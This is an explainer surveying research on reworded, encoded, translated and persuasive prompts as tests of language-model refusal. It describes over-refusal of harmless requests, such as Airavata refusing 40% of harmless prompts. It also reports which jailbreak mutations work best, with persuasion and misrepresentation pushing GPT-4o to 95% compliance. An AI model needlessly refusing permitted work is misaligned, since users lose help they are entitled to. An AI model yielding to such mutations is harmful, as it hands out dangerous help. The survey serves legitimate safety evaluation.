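# Linguistic mutations of prompts as a test of language model safety

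## What is a mutated prompt, and what does it test?

A mutated prompt is a request to a language model that someone has reworded, respelled, encoded or translated without changing what is requested. Researchers use mutated prompts to test refusal, which is when a chatbot declines to help with something harmful. They start with a harmful request in plain words, usually English (the base prompt), and record whether the model refuses it. Then they send the same request misspelled, in slang, in a cipher, in Tamil or with an argument attached, and record whether the model still refuses. Each such change is called a mutation, and each version of the request, including the base prompt, is called a surface form.

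### Safety training and refusal

A large language model first learns languages and facts, including dangerous ones, by predicting text from a very large body of writing. This stage does little to make it withhold what it has learned, and refusal comes mostly from later training. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) outlines the usual procedure. People judge responses to sensitive prompts, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the developer adjusts the language model until its responses score well with the second model. Testers then try to get the model to answer prompts it was trained to refuse, which is called jailbreaking. The developer fixes the weaknesses they find with more training or with a guard model, a separate classifier that screens prompts or responses for harmful content.

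OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes the older method of safety training as a binary decision about the prompt, in which the model either complies fully or refuses, depending on how harmful the request looks. With GPT-5, in 2025, the company began basing the training signal on the response instead. Training reduces the reward for responses that break the safety policy, more so for severe breaches, and rewards safe responses for being helpful. Models trained this way often give the harmless part of an answer and withhold the rest, which makes it harder to score whether they refused.

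### What one wording leaves open

Suppose a benchmark includes a request for help with a scam only once, as an English command, and the model refuses. The model may have recognized the request's purpose, in which case it should also refuse the same request in French or with typos. Or training may have tied refusal to certain words and sentence structures, in which case the model might comply if the wording changes. One trial per request can't distinguish between these explanations. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out that safety benchmarks usually use one English phrasing to represent an intent in general, which assumes the first explanation is correct. All 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, which much of the early work used, are phrased as commands.

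Refusals of harmless requests give some reason to doubt the assumption. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model from 2024, refused to give a user guidance on a website for debatable content and free speech. The request is harmless, though "debatable content" may sound dangerous. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) warns that current safety training can leave models responding to shallow cues instead of differences in meaning. If a phrase can make a model refuse a harmless request, then removing a phrase from a harmful request might make the model comply, and mutation tests check whether this happens.

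A model can also still refuse a request when its form changes. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* includes a sample of reasoning in which o1, a 2024 model, decodes an encoded request, identifies it as disallowed and declines.

The test depends on intent preservation, meaning that the mutated prompt must still make the same request as the base prompt. Machine translation sometimes changes the request, and a model with a weak grasp of the language sometimes misreads it. Yong and colleagues found that GPT-4 took "script", in a translated request for a malicious program, to mean a script for the theatre. A harmless answer based on such a misreading doesn't show whether safety training worked.

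### The four families

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a refusal benchmark, sorts mutations into persuasion, writing style, encoding and translation. The base prompt here is "How do I descale a kettle?", since a harmless request shows the differences as well as a harmful one would.

| Family | Mutation | The kettle request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion | Authority endorsement | "The manufacturer recommends descaling every month. Following that advice, how do I descale a kettle?" |
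| Persuasion | Logical appeal | "Limescale wastes electricity, so removing it saves money. How do I descale a kettle?" |
| Writing style | Misspelling | "how do i descael a ketle" |
| Writing style | Slang | "yo how do I get the gunk out my kettle" |
| Writing style | Dialect (Scots) | "How dae I get the fur oot ma kettle?" |
| Writing style | Jargon | "What procedure removes calcium carbonate deposits from a domestic kettle?" |
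| Encoding | ASCII codes | "How do I descale a 107 101 116 116 108 101?" |
| Encoding | Caesar shift of three | "How do I descale a nhwwoh?" |
| Translation | French | "Comment détartrer une bouilloire ?" |
| Translation | Code-switching | "How do I détartrer my bouilloire?" |
| Translation | Transliteration (Russian) | "Kak ochistit chainik ot nakipi?" |

Persuasion keeps the request and adds a reason to grant it. A change of writing style keeps the request in English but replaces or corrupts its words. Encoding replaces the letters by rule. ASCII, the standard numbering of characters in computing, turns k into 107 and e into 101, while a Caesar shift moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The table encodes only one word, for legibility, but tests encode the whole request. Translation has several variants, and *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a benchmark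 covering 18 languages, tests four of them: plain translation; code-switching, which mixes languages within one prompt; transliteration, which writes a language in a script other than its usual one; and translationese, the stilted phrasing that translation tends to produce.

How mutations are grouped into families is partly a matter of judgment. Xie and colleagues class role play as a writing style, whereas *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) puts it in a family of impersonation and fiction. That paper also groups misspelling with encoding, on the grounds that both distort the surface of the text to make it unlike what the model saw in safety training. Researchers also choose what form the base prompt takes. The base prompts in SORRY-Bench are all commands, so by its rules the kettle request would begin as "Explain how to descale a kettle", and the question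 would count as a mutation.

### Mutations without an attacker

Apart from ASCII codes, which nobody types by accident, most of the mutations in the table are things people write every day. People make typing errors, use the dialect they grew up with, and mix two languages because everyone around them does. Nurses and electricians use technical terms where a layman would not, and many people explain why they are asking before they ask.

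*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between two scenarios. In the unintentional scenario, a person asks a harmful question in their own language and bypasses the safeguards without meaning to. In the intentional scenario, someone combines the translated question with an English prompt written to make the model break its rules. The distinction changes who is at risk. One question in the study concerned self-harm, where a failed refusal endangers the user. Deng and colleagues simulated the unintentional scenario by having native speakers translate English prompts, so their results show what could happen to such a user, but not how often it does.

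Over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, is also a problem for ordinary users. If a model refused questions in Scots about kettles, a test built only from harmful prompts would not detect it.

### Suffixes and long conversations

The same literature covers two other kinds of attack, whose results do not carry over to mutations. The first is the computer-optimised suffix. A program with access to an open model's internals tries out changes to a string of characters at the end of a harmful request, keeping those that bring the model closer to complying. The resulting string is usually gibberish. Yong and colleagues cite a 47% success rate for this method against an early 2023 version of GPT-4. Such results show that a determined search can find a gap in a model's safeguards, but they are weak evidence about how the model handles wordings that people use.

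The second is pressure over many turns, in which a user moves towards a harmful goal in steps that each look innocent. No single message restates the base prompt, so there are no two wordings to compare. Developers test the two separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, covers both single prompts and whole conversations in which another model plays a user following a written plan. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product adds), Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.90% of single harmful prompts on child safety, but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of the conversations on that subject. The two tests use different grading rules, so the gap is only approximate. Still, a model can do very well on isolated prompts, in any wording, and remain weaker in conversation.

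### The basic measures

The compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts to which a model gives substantive help. Papers also call it the fulfilment rate, the attack success rate or the unsafe rate. Xie and colleagues count a response as compliance if its content gives that help, even after an opening apology, and they count a response that opens with "Sure" but gives no help as a refusal. Anthropic reports a harmless response rate, which is roughly 100% minus the compliance rate. For Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, it was 94.67% over seven languages. In some of the failures, the model declined the explicit request but then gave practical detail on closely related matters.

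Compliance and refusal rates do not always add up to 100%, because some responses neither comply nor refuse. When Yong and colleagues sent GPT-4 harmful requests in Hmong in 2023, it complied with 28.85% and refused 4.62%. The remaining two thirds of the responses were unclear, such as nonsense or a translation of the prompt instead of an answer. Xie and colleagues would count those as refusals. A low compliance rate can therefore mean that the model refused or that it did not understand the request, and readers often cannot tell which from the published number.

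Over-refusal is the same measurement on harmless prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas took both measures on 21 open models, most of them released before 2025, and found almost no correlation (r = −0.032). One of the models, Airavata, refused 40.70% of harmless prompts on a benchmark of borderline requests and still complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones. Newer models can do far better on over-refusal. Fable 5.1, again without a system prompt, refused none of Anthropic's harmless prompts. The harm gap is a useful way to combine the two measures. It is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on matched harmless prompts in the same surface form. If a model refuses 90% of harmful misspelled prompts and 70% of the matched harmless ones, the gap is 20 points, and most of what looked like caution was a response to the misspelling.

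Someone has to label all these responses, and there are usually thousands. Searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" is cheap and bad. Zhou and colleagues tried a detector of that type, and it marked under 1% of responses as unsafe, missing most of the real cases. The standard tool is therefore a judge model, a language model that reads each response and labels it as compliance or refusal. Researchers check the judge against human labels, commonly with Cohen's kappa:

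$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of responses on which judge and human agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Deng and colleagues measured 0.86 for GPT-4 as a judge. But Al Hasan and Biswas ran two judges over the same responses, and the judges agreed with each other closely on over-refusal and much less on harmful compliance, the label that matters most in a mutation test.

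### How researchers sort languages

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models, however many people speak it. Bengali has about 285 million native speakers, but Deng and colleagues class it as low-resource. They classify languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web. Languages above 1% are high-resource, those from 0.1% to 1% are medium-resource, and those below 0.1% are low-resource.

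*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes by counting labelled datasets in two research catalogues and pages on Wikipedia. Class 5 has seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Russian and Korean are in class 4, Bengali and Hebrew in class 3, and Zulu and Irish in class 2. Class 0 has 2,191 languages with almost no datasets or pages, spoken by about a billion people in total.

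The schemes classify some languages differently, and so do the safety papers. Yong and colleagues put Bengali in the middle group and Arabic in the high one, while Deng and colleagues class Bengali as low and Arabic as medium. The two papers' averages for "low-resource languages" therefore cover different sorts of language. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, found limited consensus on what the term means. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, counted 1,073 languages that researchers had described with this or a similar term. They propose a score from 0 to 100 based on six kinds of resource, and nearly three quarters of the world's languages score below 10. All these measures are stand-ins for the amount of each language in a particular model's training data, which outsiders do not know for a proprietary model such as GPT-4.

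### From separate attacks to benchmarks

The early studies each tested one family of mutations. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues tried ciphers, while Yong and colleagues and Deng and colleagues tried translation. A 2024 paper on persuasion catalogued forty techniques. In the best-known result from that period, Yong and colleagues got GPT-4 to help with 79% of harmful requests in at least one of four low-resource languages, compared with under 1% in English. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) concludes that simple translation no longer gets past the safeguards effectively, although *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, still finds more failures in such languages. Benchmarks meanwhile began to compare mutations. In *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) rewrote their prompts in uncommon dialects and with endorsements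 from authority. SORRY-Bench, the same year, applied twenty mutations from all four families to one set of requests.

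## What did the main side-by-side benchmark of mutations find?

The early studies used different prompts and scoring, so readers couldn't compare their results to learn whether slang weakens refusal more than a cipher does. SORRY-Bench allows that comparison. Xie and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on its twenty mutations and used one judge model to score every response. Persuasion raised compliance far more than any other family of mutations, by up to 67 percentage points. Translation and most style changes raised compliance in some models and lowered it in others, while encoding nearly always lowered it.

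### Making the prompts

Xie and colleagues started from ten older safety datasets, which covered some topics much more heavily than others, with fraud appearing over three times as often as self-harm. They merged the datasets' topic lists and had GPT-4 sort existing prompts into the merged list. Four authors read the prompts that did not fit and revised the list, repeating this until they agreed it needed no more changes.

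The final list has 44 categories in four domains. Five concern hate speech, nineteen concern crimes and torts, fifteen concern topics that some developers consider inappropriate (fake news, adult content, religious promotion), and five concern advice that a chatbot may not be qualified to give, such as medical or legal advice. Nine people gathered ten prompts for each category, reusing old ones where they could and writing the rest. Only 26 of the 440 prompts are identical to one in the older datasets. According to the *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset (2025/03)* (2025), an earlier version also included a category for impersonation, which the developers removed because its definition was ambiguous and most models complied with such requests.

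The collectors had to choose prompts that a model could not answer safely, but the prompts still vary widely in how harmful they are. One is a request for help drafting a lease for a house in New Jersey, which few developers would want a model to refuse. Across the 56 models that Xie and colleagues tested on base prompts, average compliance was 74% to 80% for legal advice, promoting religion and promoting ethical beliefs, but 9% to 11% for harassment, sexual crimes and crimes against children. A base compliance rate of 20% or 30% therefore partly reflects what the developer allows. GPT-4o complied with more base prompts than GPT-3.5 did, which Xie and colleagues attribute to rules OpenAI published in May 2024 that permit discussion of adult topics and general legal or medical information.

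GPT-4 rewrote each prompt in six writing styles (question, slang, uncommon dialect, technical terms, role play and misspellings) and with five persuasion techniques (logical appeal, authority endorsement, expert endorsement, evidence-based persuasion and misrepresentation). In misrepresentation, the user lies about who they are or why they are asking. Four other mutations were encodings in ASCII codes, a Caesar shift, Morse code and Atbash, which swaps a with z, b with y and so on. The last five were Google Translate versions in Malayalam, Tamil, Marathi, simplified Chinese and French. Applying the 20 mutations to 440 prompts produced 8,800 mutated prompts.

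A model may answer a Tamil prompt in Tamil or an encoded prompt in encoded text, so Xie and colleagues decode the responses or translate them into English before the judge reads them. The judge compares each response with the base prompt and is not shown the mutated one. This partly protects against rewrites that change the prompt's intent. If GPT-4 softened a request and the model helped with the softer version, the response would not fulfill the base prompt, and the judge should label it a refusal.

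### Training and checking the judge

Six of the authors labelled 7,040 responses from various models by hand. For each of the 440 requests, they labelled eight responses to the base prompt and eight to mutated versions. They judged 30.4% of all the responses compliant. When all six labelled the same 100 responses, the average kappa between pairs of annotators was 90.5 out of 100. They used 2,640 of the labels to train candidate judges and the other 4,400 to test them.

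| Judge | Kappa (× 100) | Refusals labelled correctly | Compliant responses labelled correctly | Time per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 83.8 | 95.0% | 89.0% | 112 s |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 81.0 | 91.1% | 93.4% | 11 s |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 78.9 | 96.5% | 79.6% | 260 s |
| WildGuard (a guard model) | 60.6 | 73.8% | 97.7% | 13 s |
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 53.9 | 97.5% | 49.3% | 18 s |
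| Keyword matching | 37.3 | 74.5% | 65.9% | about 0 s |

Fine-tuning on the human labels made a model with 7 billion parameters slightly more accurate than GPT-4o. Without fine-tuning, small models sometimes refused to judge because the text looked harmful. Xie and colleagues chose the fine-tuned Mistral-7B, which is fast and which anyone can run unchanged years later. Its training data included labelled responses to each of the 440 requests, so its kappa of 81.0 is weak evidence of how it would do on other prompts.

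The columns for the two kinds of error matter as much as kappa. If a model truly complies with a share $c$ of prompts, and the judge's error rates hold, the fine-tuned Mistral-7B will report

$$m = 0.934\,c + 0.089\,(1 - c)$$

For a true rate of 30%, the formula gives 34%. GPT-4o would report 26% on the same responses, because it misses about a fifth of the compliant ones. A model that refused everything would score 8.9% under the formula. In practice, the judge's errors are uneven. The judge gives several models a rate of zero under ciphers, so it seldom marks gibberish as compliant and must make more of its errors elsewhere.

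Responses to mutated prompts are harder to label, both for people and for automated judges. Each annotator needed about two hours to label the base responses and five to label an equal number of responses to mutated prompts. Some models repeated translated requests instead of answering them, and encoded requests often produced nonsense. Models sometimes answered persuasive prompts with tidy bulleted lists that looked helpful but didn't provide what was requested. The fine-tuned judge can also mistake such lists for compliance. When one model was asked for a website presenting eating disorders as healthy, it outlined a site about balanced meals and exercise instead, and the judge labelled this as compliance. The judge can also label a response as non-compliant when the model does what was asked and then adds a disclaimer.

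### Eight models from 2023 and 2024

The table shows each model's compliance rate on base prompts, followed by the change in percentage points under each family of mutations. For families with several mutations, it shows the lowest and highest change. Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi have their own column because their results differ sharply from those for Chinese and French.

| Model | Base | Writing style | Persuasion | Encoding | Malayalam, Tamil, Marathi | Chinese / French |
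| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 30% | +2 to +19 | +52 to +65 | −30 to +16 | −4 to +1 | +2 / +2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | −1 to +15 | +37 to +64 | −16 to −14 | +20 to +22 | +7 / +5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22% | −4 to +10 | +23 to +38 | −22 to −20 | +27 to +38 | +6 / +5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 35% | −1 to +10 | +27 to +45 | −35 to −32 | +22 to +34 | +4 / +8 |
| Gemma-7B | 18% | −4 to +17 | +49 to +67 | −18 | +55 to +60 | +13 / +8 |
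| Vicuna-7B | 35% | −8 to +19 | +22 to +42 | −34 to −30 | −27 to −20 | +15 / +7 |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | −13 to +30 | +5 to +22 | −67 to −65 | −58 to −28 | +3 / +7 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 68% | −11 to +28 | 0 to +23 | −68 to −67 | −53 to −24 | −3 / −1 |

GPT-4o complied with 30% of the 440 base prompts, or about 132. Misrepresentation raised its compliance to 95%, while the Atbash cipher lowered it to zero. GPT-4o complied with 49% of the same requests when they were written in technical terms, 46% in the Caesar cipher, 31% in Tamil and 10% in Morse code.

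OpenAI's permissive rules can't explain GPT-4o's 95% compliance under misrepresentation. Hate speech and crime make up 24 of the 44 categories, or 240 prompts. GPT-4o refused only about 22 prompts under misrepresentation, and even if all of those were in the 24 categories, it complied with roughly nine in ten requests for hate speech or help with a crime. It was the most compliant of the eight models under misrepresentation, though it was in the middle of the group on base prompts.

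Mistral-7B started at 67%, so persuasion had much less room to raise its score. Misrepresentation raised it 22 points to 89%, and role play raised it to 97%. Its score also fell much further than GPT-4o's, to 2% or less under every encoding and to 9% in Malayalam, where GPT-4o complied with 26%. Xie and colleagues attribute the low Malayalam score to Mistral-7B's poor command of the language, so it doesn't necessarily mean the model is safer than GPT-4o. They explain most of the low scores under encoding the same way, since failing to understand a request scores the same as refusing it.

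Averages over all twenty mutations are therefore hard to interpret. GPT-4o's average is roughly 47% and Mistral-7B's is roughly 53%, though their base rates are 37 points apart. Persuasion raises GPT-4o's average above its base rate, while ciphers and Indian languages that Mistral-7B could not follow pull its average below its base rate.

The ranges in Xie and colleagues' text differ slightly from those in their table. They say that persuasion raised compliance by 5 to 66 points, while the table shows 0 to 67. For models that refused questions more often than commands, they say that compliance fell by 2 to 13 points, while the table shows 1 to 13. They also say that encoding lowered compliance by at least 15 points, but GPT-3.5 fell by 14 under the Caesar cipher. Most of these differences look like rounding. The zero, however, is an exception to their statement that all five persuasion techniques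 work, because evidence-based persuasion did not change OpenChat's compliance rate.

Many of the changes in the writing-style column are too small to mean much. A rate of 30% on 440 prompts has a margin of error of about four points either way. When Xie and colleagues retested six open models with random sampling switched off, the base rates changed by −3 to +5 points. Misspellings changed compliance by no more than two points in five of the eight models, which is well within that noise. Technical terms were the only style that raised compliance in every model, by 8 to 19 points. Settings unrelated to the request can have a larger effect. When the researchers left out Llama-2-7B's standard formatting markers around the user's message, its compliance on base prompts rose from 14% to 44%.

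### Limits of the design

Because of limited computing power, the mutation test covered only eight models. None was a Claude or Gemini model, so the test left out Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5, which had the lowest compliance rates on base prompts (below 10%). It is unknown whether persuasion would have raised their compliance as much as it raised GPT-4o's.

Each base prompt has only one rewrite per mutation, so the benchmark cannot measure how much compliance would vary across, for example, several slang versions of the same request. Averaging over 440 requests evens out accidents of phrasing, but it does not remove habits that run through all of GPT-4's rewrites. The slang result therefore applies to slang as GPT-4 writes it, which may differ a good deal from how people talk. Google Translate translated both the prompts and the responses, so a change in the Tamil score may come from the model's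 behaviour in Tamil or from translation errors in either the prompts or the responses.

SORRY-Bench also has no matched harmless requests, so it can't be used to calculate a harm gap. Xie and colleagues recommend running a test of over-refusal alongside it. They chose mutations that an ordinary user with bad intentions could apply and left out attacks that search for the most effective wording, so an attacker might achieve higher rates than those reported. The prompts are public, so developers may train on them, by accident or on purpose.

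### Open models in 2026

The fullest breakdown for a newer model comes from *PSYCHOSAFE*, in which Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) set out to train models to refuse in a more supportive way, for instance by pointing a suicidal user to a helpline. Their base model was Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba. They used SORRY-Bench, with the same fine-tuned Mistral-7B judge, to check that refusal still held. They left out 37 base prompts that also appeared in their training data and ran every mutation except the question style on the remaining 403.

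| Surface form | Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | GPT-4o (2024) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base prompt | 17.1% | 30% |
| Logical appeal | 59.3% | 90% |
| Misrepresentation | 49.4% | 95% |
| Evidence-based persuasion | 45.2% | 82% |
| Expert endorsement | 30.8% | 90% |
| Slang | 21.8% | 42% |
| Role play | 16.1% | 35% |
| Tamil | 34.7% | 31% |
| Malayalam | 29.5% | 26% |
| Simplified Chinese | 16.9% | 32% |
| French | 15.6% | 32% |
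| Morse code | 16.4% | 10% |
| ASCII codes | 10.4% | 42% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.7% | 46% |
| Atbash | 0.5% | 0% |

The columns show which results recur, but not progress over time, because the two models come from different companies. Persuasion is again the strongest family, and a logical appeal more than triples Qwen's base rate. Qwen complies about twice as often in Tamil as in English, a weakness that GPT-4o did not have in 2024. The Caesar cipher, which raised GPT-4o's compliance, lowers Qwen's.

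Qwen3.5-27B averages 25.4% over the nineteen mutations, against 17.1% on base prompts. Nearly all of the difference comes from the five persuasion techniques, and the other fourteen mutations average about 18%. The encodings lower that figure, and without them the remaining ten styles and languages average about 22%. Barmina and colleagues repeated the test on a related model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and found much the same pattern, with a base rate of 17.9% and an average of 26.9%. The clearest difference was that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B complied with 12.9% of prompts in the Caesar cipher.

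They also varied the system prompt. A single line telling the model to be a helpful assistant lowered compliance on base prompts from 17.1% to 13.2% but did not change the average over mutations. Anyone who tested only the base prompts would have concluded that the line improved safety. A long prompt about supportive refusal lowered the average over mutations to 19.0%, though logical appeals still succeeded 46.2% of the time.

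After fine-tuning on about 7,000 examples of supportive refusal, the model's compliance fell to practically zero in all nineteen mutations. The judge found compliance in 9 of 22,971 responses to mutated prompts, and on inspection those 9 were garbled text. The improvement did not carry over to XSTest, a benchmark that pairs harmless prompts with similar-looking unsafe ones. There the model refused only 17.0% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 59.0% before the fine-tuning. Barmina and colleagues suggest that it treats those prompts as outside the areas it was trained on. Their training data and SORRY-Bench draw on the same public datasets, so even with the shared prompts removed, the model may have learned to recognize the kind of request that benchmarks contain.

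Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested all twenty mutations on 17 model configurations, including several small open models. For each model, they report the mutation with the highest compliance rate. Qwen2.5-1.5B (2024) went from 13.1% on base prompts to 91.5%. Four sizes of Qwen3 (2025) reached 92.6% to 95.3%, and 97.9% to 99.1% when allowed to reason before answering. The reasoning model VibeThinker-3B (2026) reached 58.8%. Users would not see these worst-case rates in ordinary use, but the results show that a small model can refuse most base prompts and still comply with over 90% of them when the wording changes.

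### Commercial models in 2026

Latif and colleagues also tested three commercial models on the base prompts. They scored the responses with both the SORRY-Bench judge and Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled each answer as safe or unsafe.

| Model | SORRY-Bench judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 5.5% |
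| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1% | 5.7% |

The SORRY-Bench judge ranks all three commercial models below a tiny open model from 2024, while the other judge ranks them above it. Part of the disagreement is probably due to the judges' different definitions. A competent lease fulfils a request for a lease, so the SORRY-Bench judge should count it, even though nothing about it is unsafe. The five advice categories contain only 50 prompts, though, and the two judges' totals for GPT-5.5 differ by about 60. Another part may come from the SORRY-Bench judge's tendency to count lists as fulfilling the request. Newer models often decline the harmful part of a request and offer something safe instead, and the judge was trained on responses from older models, so it may count the safe alternative as fulfilment.

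GPT-5.5's low rate is also partly due to how Latif and colleagues counted. OpenAI's systems blocked the exchange on 37 of the 440 prompts, and the model returned nothing on another 54. All 91 were scored as safe. Among the responses that contained text, 4.3% were unsafe. The overall rate therefore measures the model together with whatever filters surround it, which reflects what users encounter but is weaker evidence about the model's own training.

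Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, tested rewordings on two of the same models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They took 97 SORRY-Bench prompts that a model should clearly refuse, and both models refused more than 95% of them. A program produced 1,836 rewordings with seven operations of its own, such as replacing words with near-synonyms, adding or deleting an adjective, changing "I" to "a person" and paraphrasing the whole sentence. Three judge models voted on each response. By their votes, a model refused the base prompt but complied with a rewording in 312 cases.

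Three researchers then read all 312 flagged cases to check whether the rewording still made the same harmful request and whether the model had actually helped with it. Only 19 cases passed both checks, which lowers the apparent failure rate across both models and all the rewordings from 8.5% to 0.5%. One of the three judges was WildGuard, which mislabelled about a quarter of refusals as compliance in tests by Xie and colleagues, so the large number of false alarms is not surprising. The researchers read only the flagged cases, so they may have missed failures among the rest.

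Even the 19 need careful interpretation. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to list slurs against one racial group but listed slurs against another in all five attempts. This is inconsistent, but swapping the group changes the request, and the new wording also read more like a question about which slurs exist than a request for slurs to use. The seven operations are also much milder than most of SORRY-Bench's mutations, with no persuasion, ciphers or translation. The low failure rate therefore suggests that small edits rarely get past these two models' safeguards, but it doesn't show how the models would respond to the mutations that worked best on GPT-4o and Qwen.

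### Is the benchmark saturated?

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to its limit that it can no longer distinguish between them. AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank*, a Stanford catalogue of AI test results, lists SORRY-Bench as saturated but gives no criterion for the label. The catalogue's analysis covers 7,200 human-labelled responses from Xie and colleagues' work, across 31 models, 450 prompts and 19 conditions. The 450 prompts suggest that the analysis used an earlier version of the dataset, from before the developers dropped the impersonation category.

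AIMS fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing exams, which estimates how able each student is and how difficult each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The version used here adds a term for the condition:

$$p = \sigma(\theta - z + c)$$

In this formula, $p$ is the probability that a response gets a particular label, and $\theta$, $z$ and $c$ are numbers for the model, the prompt and the condition, such as slang or a cipher. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. AIMS fitted the formula to 80% of the responses and tested it on the rest. Given one response with each label, the formula ranked the two correctly 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

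Knowing the model, the prompt and the condition is therefore enough to predict most labels. But the formula gives each condition a single number, which pushes every model in the same direction, so it can be wrong about a condition's effect on a given model. Among the eight models, Tamil raised Gemma-7B's compliance by 56 points and lowered Mistral-7B's by 49.

AIMS also found that 8 of the 31 models had the same label on every response in the sample. For those models, the data place no limit on $\theta$, so the analysis cannot measure how far they are from the others or from one another. This may partly explain the saturation label. But the response labels come from responses to the original study, so they cannot show whether 2026 models have outgrown the benchmark. The later reruns suggest that its mutated prompts still separate models well. The most effective mutation got 58.8% compliance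 from VibeThinker-3B and over 90% from every size of Qwen3.

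## How much does persuasion weaken refusal?

SORRY-Bench compares each persuasive prompt with the bare request, so the large effects it reports for persuasion reflect everything the rewriting changed, including extra length, an invented setting and any softening of what the user asks for. Experiments that isolate the persuasive element still find an effect, but it is smaller on recent models and varies widely with the model and the rest of the prompt.

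### Forty techniques

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) list 40 persuasion techniques, including all five in SORRY-Bench. They draw on psychology, marketing and other fields, and group the techniques into strategies (13 by their count, though their table has 15 headings). They call 31 of the techniques ethical, such as praise and appeals to evidence, and nine unethical, such as threats and false promises.

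Each entry has a definition and an example of one person trying to get another to stop smoking. The plain request is "Please quit smoking." The logical appeal adds that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, that each cigarette takes 11 minutes off the smoker's life, and that quitting reverses some of the damage. A version based on social proof might mention how many of the smoker's friends have quit.

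Zeng and colleagues trained a model to rewrite harmful requests in this way and tested the results on GPT-3.5. They wrote 20 versions of each of 42 requests for each technique, or 33,600 prompts in all. GPT-3.5 refused all the requests in their plain form. Logical appeal and authority endorsement were among the most effective techniques, with success rates over 60% in some categories, and threats were among the weaker ones. Success also depended on the topic of the request. Logical appeals worked well on requests for unauthorised legal advice and less well on political campaigning, while appeals to negative emotion showed the reverse pattern.

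The paper's best-known result comes from a second experiment, on 50 requests from AdvBench. There, Zeng and colleagues succeeded with 92% of requests on Llama 2, 94% on GPT-3.5 and 92% on GPT-4, all models from 2023. Those figures allow 10 trials per request, and one trial means running through all 40 techniques. A request therefore counted as a success if any one of up to 400 prompts got a response with the judge's highest harm score. If each of $n$ prompts works with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is

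$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With 400 prompts, a success rate of only 0.63% per prompt is enough to reach 92%. GPT-4's real rate was probably higher, because a rate of 0.63% would give 53% after three trials, and Zeng and colleagues measured 88%. GPT-4 evidently complied with most requests early and kept refusing a few. But the 92% doesn't show how often a single persuasive prompt works, which is what SORRY-Bench measures. Claude 1 and Claude 2 complied with none of the requests in three trials.

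Later results with the same techniques are weaker. *The Trojan Knowledge* (2025) tested the five that SORRY-Bench used and found that they consistently did poorly against commercial models with strong safeguards.

### The Wharton experiments

The most careful measurements come from a group at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. The group includes Robert Cialdini, the psychologist known for seven principles of persuasion: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity (a sense of shared identity).

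For each principle, the group wrote a persuasive prompt and a matched control of similar length, tone and content but without the persuasive cue. For authority, the persuasive version of the kettle request might begin "A heating engineer said you could help me" and the control "A man at the bus stop said you could help me". Both mention a third person and are longer than the bare question, so if the first gets more compliance, the engineer's standing is the likely reason.

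Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, applied this design to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. One request was to insult the user, and the other was to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. They ran 1,000 conversations for each combination of request, principle and prompt type, 28,000 in total. Compliance averaged 33.3% with the control prompts and 72.0% with the persuasive ones. When they added three more insults and two more drugs, the average increase in compliance from persuasion fell from 39 percentage points to 28.

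The same paper reports a much weaker effect in a pilot on GPT-4o, the larger model. In 12 of 49 combinations of request and principle, GPT-4o complied every time with the control prompt, and in another 10 it never complied with either prompt. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%.

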